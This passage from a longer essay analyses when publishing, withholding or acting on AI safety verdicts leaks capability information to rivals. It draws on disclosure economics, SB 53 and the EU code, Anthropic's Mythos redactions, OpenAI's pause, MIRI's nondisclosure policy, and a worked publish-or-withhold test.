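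GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, so it is easy to suspect that such warnings are partly publicity. Gary Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who found the Mythos claims overhyped and thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The expert didn't doubt some of the results, but objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that the role people had played in the tests was unclear.

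The more often companies would issue a warning about an unremarkable model, the more a reader should discount warnings for this reason. Suppose one new model in five is a major advance, and companies always warn about those. If they also warn about one in ten of the rest, a warning raises the chance that a model is a major advance from 20% to 71%. If they warn about half of the rest, the chance rises only to 33%, and if they warn about every model, it stays at 20%.

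The usual reply is that Anthropic gave up revenue, which a company with an ordinary model would be less willing to do. This is some evidence, but a company without enough chips to serve an expensive model to everyone would give up little revenue by restricting it. Outside testing is better evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found the model a step up from earlier ones, in a field that was already improving quickly. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the restriction reasonable on the day it was announced. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin responded to the charge that his own explainer video had been too alarmist, and put the chance that people had overstated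 the model's cyber capabilities at 50/50.

Epoch AI's results suggest that the warning was mostly accurate about the model's ability to exploit flaws but perhaps overstated its ability to find them. An accurate warning can also be good advertising. The motive for warning affects the leak only by changing how often companies warn, since buyers and rivals both learn from the announcement that the model is powerful.

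### What readers infer from silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who says nothing about quality may reveal it anyway. Their argument applies to safety verdicts too. Suppose the verdicts on five companies' systems are safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each company can publish its score or keep quiet, and wants readers to think its system is as safe as possible.

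If nobody published, readers would assume the average, 50, for every system. The companies with 90 and 70 would do better by publishing. The other three average 30, so the company with 50 publishes too. That leaves 30 and 10, which average 20, so the company with 30 also publishes. Only the worst company stays silent, and readers can work out its score. Economists call this *unravelling*.

It depends on several assumptions:

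- Readers know that each company has a verdict.
- A company can stay silent but can't publish a false score.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Every company wants to look safer, and readers know this and draw the right conclusion from silence.

The first assumption is often false. Suppose half of all companies never asked for a verdict, and their systems are on average as safe as the others. A company's silence could then mean that it has no verdict to publish. If the companies with 30 and 10 stay silent, readers can't distinguish them from those that never asked, and readers who understand the situation estimate about 41 for a silent company.

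A drawback to publishing has a similar effect. If publishing takes away the equivalent of 15 points, the company with 30 would end up with 15. It does better by staying silent with the worst company, since readers then give it 20. A company may keep a favourable verdict quiet for this reason if rivals would also learn from it that the design works. Readers then can't tell whether a silent company has an unsafe system or a valuable secret.

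Unravelling can also help a reckless rival find designs that work. If companies published every "safe" verdict on the 1,000 designs and no other verdicts, the rival could infer that any design without a published verdict was unsafe, and would raise its estimate that such a design works from 20% to 71%. If companies had asked about only half the designs, chosen at random, those without a published verdict would include 500 that never received one and 70 judged unsafe. Of these 570 designs, 150 work, so the rival's estimate would rise only to 26%.

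Outsiders can infer more from a missing safety report when the company has promised to publish one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to publishing its findings with each frontier release, so readers would notice if a report were missing. Anthropic's policy requires a public discussion of risk when it deploys a significantly more capable model. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this discussion came late. Anthropic published it with the announcement on 7 April, but by its own account many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Whether the rule covered that early access is open to interpretation. Either way, outsiders who didn't know that partners had the model couldn't have known a report was missing, so they couldn't have inferred anything from its absence.

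### What a company's actions reveal

A company can keep a verdict secret and still act on it in ways others can see, such as starting or stopping a large training run.

Suppose a company privately asks a perfect predictor about one of the 1,000 designs, and a rival learns whether the company goes on to build it. What the rival should conclude depends on what the company asked:

| The company builds the design only if it | Chance that it works if the company builds it | Chance that it works if the company drops it |
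|---|---|---|
| Is safe | 12% | 71% |
| Is safe and works | 100% | 11% |

A rival who sees a company drop a design might conclude that the design probably works or that it probably doesn't, depending on what the rival thinks the company asked about it.

Companies also stop work for reasons unrelated to a verdict, such as a shortage of money or chips. Even a pause for safety can have more than one cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said that the largest planned run was still on hold. It gave two reasons, the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. Someone who saw only that training had stopped couldn't have told whether OpenAI had found a dangerously capable model, a hole in its security, or both.

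Precautions that use a lot of resources are harder to fake than a press release. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A developer would have little reason to use that much to watch a model that couldn't do anything dangerous. But OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and tests with tools on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rival who learned that a new model was being monitored this way could infer only that it was at least that capable.

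### What companies may leave out

Two sets of rules now cover much of what large AI developers publish about safety. One is California's SB 53, a law signed in September 2025. The other is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI covers its duties in both places in one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

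SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as those same concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

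A company's reason for removing results from a report can reveal what they showed. If it removes its biology results "to protect public safety", readers may suspect that the model can provide dangerous information. The company could avoid this by removing the same results for every model, including the harmless ones.

Under the European code, developers send a detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They also publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards, but it must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. Developers don't have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed. If a company always used that exemption when it could, a new summary would suggest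 that its latest model was riskier than the earlier ones.

Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Mythos Preview, with redactions. It cut passages that it expected to increase the risk of misuse, as well as commercially sensitive passages whose public benefit didn't justify publishing them. Technical staff could read the full text. Anthropic also planned to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate.

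Footnotes mark where text is missing. One follows a comparison of how Mythos Preview and earlier models were developed, where the reason given is protection of intellectual property. A rival can infer that Anthropic considers something about the model's development worth hiding, but not what. The rival can still read in the published text that Mythos Preview is significantly more capable than any earlier Anthropic model and can do a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not always reliably.

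## Is the leak a reason not to ask, or not to publish?

When Anthropic cut passages from its report on Mythos Preview, it had already tested the model and restricted access to it, so it only had to decide what to tell the public. A developer with a predictor would have to decide whether to ask for a verdict on a design, what to do about the verdict, and whether to publish it. The developer can ask without publishing, and each step reveals different things to different people, but those who argue about dangerous knowledge often treat all three decisions as one.

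| Decision | Who may learn something | What they may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The predictor's operator, and anyone who steals the exchange | The design, the verdict, and whether the system rejected the question |
| Act on the answer | Anyone who can watch the company | Whether it went ahead, and perhaps why |
| Publish | Everyone | The verdict, and any explanation published with it |

A company can't avoid the second leak completely, because a verdict is only worth asking for if it could change what the company does. But outsiders learn almost nothing if the company drops a design before they have heard of it.

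### When is it worth asking?

In the table of 1,000 designs, 140 are unsafe. A designer who built all 1,000 without asking would build those 140 too, while one who asked first could avoid them all. Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves obtain one verdict in twenty, and that each stolen "unsafe" verdict leads to two harmful builds by reckless rivals that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The thieves would get 7 "unsafe" verdicts, which would cause 14 harmful builds. Asking would still prevent ten times as many. (Stolen "safe" verdicts matter less here, because in this table they make a design look less likely to work.)

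The balance is worse for a designer who is mostly curious. If this designer would have built only one design in ten, asking about all 1,000 prevents 14 harmful builds but causes 14 others. The case for asking is therefore strong only when someone is about to build the design.

### A policy of private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI do what people intend, decided to investigate freely but publish little. Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

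Some of the reasons were practical, since writing up half-formed ideas took time and few outsiders used them. But Soares also worried that a better understanding of AI might help people build more powerful systems, and he used two examples from mathematics to explain when that would happen.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. It shows how large the rounding error could be but doesn't speed up the calculation, so publishing it isn't dangerous. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought MIRI's ideas could turn out to be like either one, and that it might take many years to find out which.

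A conditional verdict seems closer to interval arithmetic, since it estimates the harm from a design without making the design work better. The explanation behind the verdict could be more like probability theory, in that it might also help someone improve the design. That is a reason to treat the two separately, and perhaps to publish the verdict without the explanation.

The policy also had a psychological purpose. Soares reported that researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought because an idea might prove dangerous years later. They said they could think more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Their own reports are the only evidence for this, but designers who expected a predictor's every verdict to become public might likewise avoid asking about the designs that worried them most.

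Soares admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, but expected it to speed up the research overall. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project was a search for a new foundation for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network through many small adjustments. Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory.

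MIRI later made policy and communications its top focus. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, said that another research push, in 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but that essentially nothing had come of it.

These failures illustrate one drawback of secrecy. In 2020, MIRI announced that it had lost hope in a broad approach without saying which ideas it had tried, so another team could have spent years repeating them. The failures don't show that secrecy was a mistake, though, because ambitious projects also fail in public, and nobody can observe a dangerous invention that secrecy prevented.

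### Does safety research speed up AI?

Some AI safety researchers argue that advances in safety almost always bring powerful AI closer. A company that gets better at making a model do what users want can sell it sooner, and its own programmers can use the model to build the next one. One example they give is honest AI, because someone can ask a truthful system for help building a dangerous one.

This argument doesn't by itself justify secrecy, because faster progress can be safer. For instance, a delay might let computing power build up and make a later jump in capability more sudden. The researchers conclude that people should consider who will receive an idea and how the recipients will use it.

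In Bengio's 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin raised a related criticism, that a predictor would be too easy to turn into an agent. LawZero already intends to do this, and Bengio replied that the agent could keep the predictor's safety guarantees. He also expected the Scientist AI to be more capable than a current model trained with the same resources, because it would reason better. But someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, so Bengio also wants international agreements on how people use the technology. If he is right about its capability, access to the predictor would probably help people build agents far more than any leaked verdict could.

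Others go further and argue that researchers should share their ideas about AI privately or not at all, because almost no research helps only with alignment (making AI do what people intend). On this view, a finding is worth publishing only if it helps alignment more than it helps capability, and few findings do, because far more people and money go into capability.

One reply uses the same imbalance to argue for publishing. Suppose there are ten capability researchers for every equally good safety researcher. If every safety researcher switched to capability, capability work would speed up by about 10%. Secrecy that made safety researchers half as productive would slow safety work by 50%. Keeping safety research secret therefore seems likely to do more harm to safety than good.

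Another reply is that AI companies already have more ideas than they can try. They ignore most outside suggestions because the hard part is finding out which ideas are correct, which takes experiments.

These are good reasons to publish ordinary research but less convincing reasons to publish a predictor's verdicts. The first reply depends on a limit to how much a small group of people can contribute to capability, and that limit might not apply to a very capable predictor. The second reply almost becomes an argument for secrecy, because a trusted verdict could give companies the evidence they lack about which ideas are correct.

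### What secrecy costs other developers

The post *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a risk it calls safety hoarding, in which a company withholds an important safety finding for commercial reasons. The company might want to be the only one ready for stricter laws, or might not want to draw attention to a safety method it considers too expensive to use. Other developers may then release models that the finding would have made safer, and several teams may waste time on the same problem.

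The evidence that AI companies do this is mostly anecdotal. A former OpenAI employee wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished, while a researcher there said most of its work on existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction) was published. The post's author suspects that most unpublished safety work is unpublished for innocent reasons, such as lack of time.

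The General Motors ignition switch recall is better evidence. The company knew that a faulty switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags while someone was driving, but it didn't recall the roughly 2.5 million cars until ten years later. It paid compensation for 124 deaths. A competitor would have gained little from learning about the switch, so worries about a leak can't justify the delay.

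Crash data from self-driving cars is a harder case. In interviews the post discusses, people in the industry told Sandhaus and colleagues that safety knowledge is a competitive advantage, and that the way a company collects and labels its data can reveal how it builds its machine-learning models. This is close to the problem with verdicts, because the data could help other companies prevent accidents but also help them copy the technology.

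A leak can be a good reason for silence or a convenient excuse. One way to tell which is to suggest that the company disclose in a form that leaks less. A company worried only about rivals should be willing to publish a conditional verdict without the explanation, or to show the full verdict to a regulator that can keep it secret. If it refuses both, it probably has another reason for silence.

The post also suggests that a trusted intermediary could pass safety findings between companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement in March 2025 under which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The full agreement wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't tell how binding it was. If a similar arrangement were used for verdicts on designs, the verdicts would go to the companies with the most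 computing power and skilled staff, which are the rivals best able to use a leak. The intermediary would have to pass on the warning while revealing as little as possible about whether the design works.

### A test for publishing

A simple rule is to publish a verdict if the harm avoided is greater than the harm added.

- The *harm avoided* is the expected reduction in harm from builders who heed the verdict.
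- The *harm added* is the expected increase in harm from builders who ignore the warning and use only what the verdict reveals about capability.

Both are changes from what would happen if nobody published the verdict. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* recommends a similar comparison for AI research in general, but warns that it is hard to make. If companies rush to use a published finding, the finding may seem to have sped up AI, even if the companies' other projects would have produced more progress.

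In an example with invented numbers, twenty builders know about an unsafe design, and each has a 10% chance of building it. Each build would cause one unit of harm. If the predictor's operator publishes the verdict "unsafe", the careful builders drop the design. The reckless ones become 40% likely to build it, because it now looks much more likely to work. The verdict therefore prevents 0.1 units of expected harm for each careful builder and adds 0.3 for each reckless one.

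| Reckless builders | Harm avoided | Harm added | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 5 of 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Makes no difference |
| 8 of 20 | 1.2 | 2.4 | No |

If a is the harm avoided per careful builder and b is the harm added per reckless builder, publishing reduces total harm as long as the share of reckless builders is below

a / (a + b) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%.

Nobody knows the real share of reckless builders, and people who disagree about publishing may have different guesses. But the operator can change the limit by changing the form of the verdict. Suppose "unsafe if it worked" would be enough to stop the careful builders, but would raise a reckless builder's chance of building the design only to 15%. The limit is then 67%. With 8 reckless builders out of 20, the harm avoided is still 1.2 but the harm added falls to 0.4, so publishing is the better choice.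 The operator should therefore look for a less revealing form of the verdict before deciding to say nothing.

It also matters whether rivals would have learned without the verdict that the design works. If half of the 8 reckless builders would soon have learned this from their own tests, the plain verdict "unsafe" adds 1.2 units of harm instead of 2.4, which equals the harm it prevents. Careful builders might also discover the danger without help, but this seems less likely, because a builder can usually find out whether a design works by building it, while the danger may stay hidden until the agent does damage. The capability information in a verdict will therefore probably stop being new to builders sooner than the warning will.

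Waiting to publish the warning until rivals know that the design works might avoid the leak, but careful builders could build the design in the meantime.

### Builders who change their behaviour

The share of reckless builders can change. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that competition pushes companies to take risks they would otherwise avoid, and that most would choose a method that was both safe and capable if they had one. If he is right, an "unsafe" verdict would stop more builders when the operator also recommended a safe design that works. But recommending one would reveal more about capability, and a reckless builder could copy the design without its safeguards.

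If careful companies heed a warning and slow down, and no law makes the others do the same, the reckless ones may take the lead. The test should count any harm that follows. A regulator who could enforce the verdict would avoid this problem, because even reckless companies would have to comply.

A "safe" verdict can increase the total risk even if every builder follows it exactly. The design described at the start had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm. If 500 companies each build it because of the verdict, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 5%. This could still be an improvement if the companies would otherwise have built something worse.

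In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger says that companies have little reason to deploy a system that hardly does what they want, but a strong incentive to deploy it once it becomes more useful, even though it still isn't trustworthy. A company may accept a small chance of a global catastrophe in exchange for a billion dollars, because it gets the money while everyone shares the risk. A limit on the risk from each build, like the first company's, therefore isn't enough to protect the public.

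The number of builders can also depend on the verdict. If few companies would build the design without a "safe" verdict and hundreds would build it with one, publishing the verdict could make it false. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues discuss the problem that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts, even if the predictor is only trying to be accurate. In the interview, Bengio's solution is to include the release of the answer in the question, so that the predictor estimates what would happen if people received that answer.

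A developer could use the same method for the disclosure test, by comparing the harm expected if the verdict becomes public with the harm expected if it stays private. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that would make a similar comparison, using a limit that Bengio thinks society should choose. The developer's comparison must also cover everyone who might eventually learn the verdict, including a rival who hears it second-hand.
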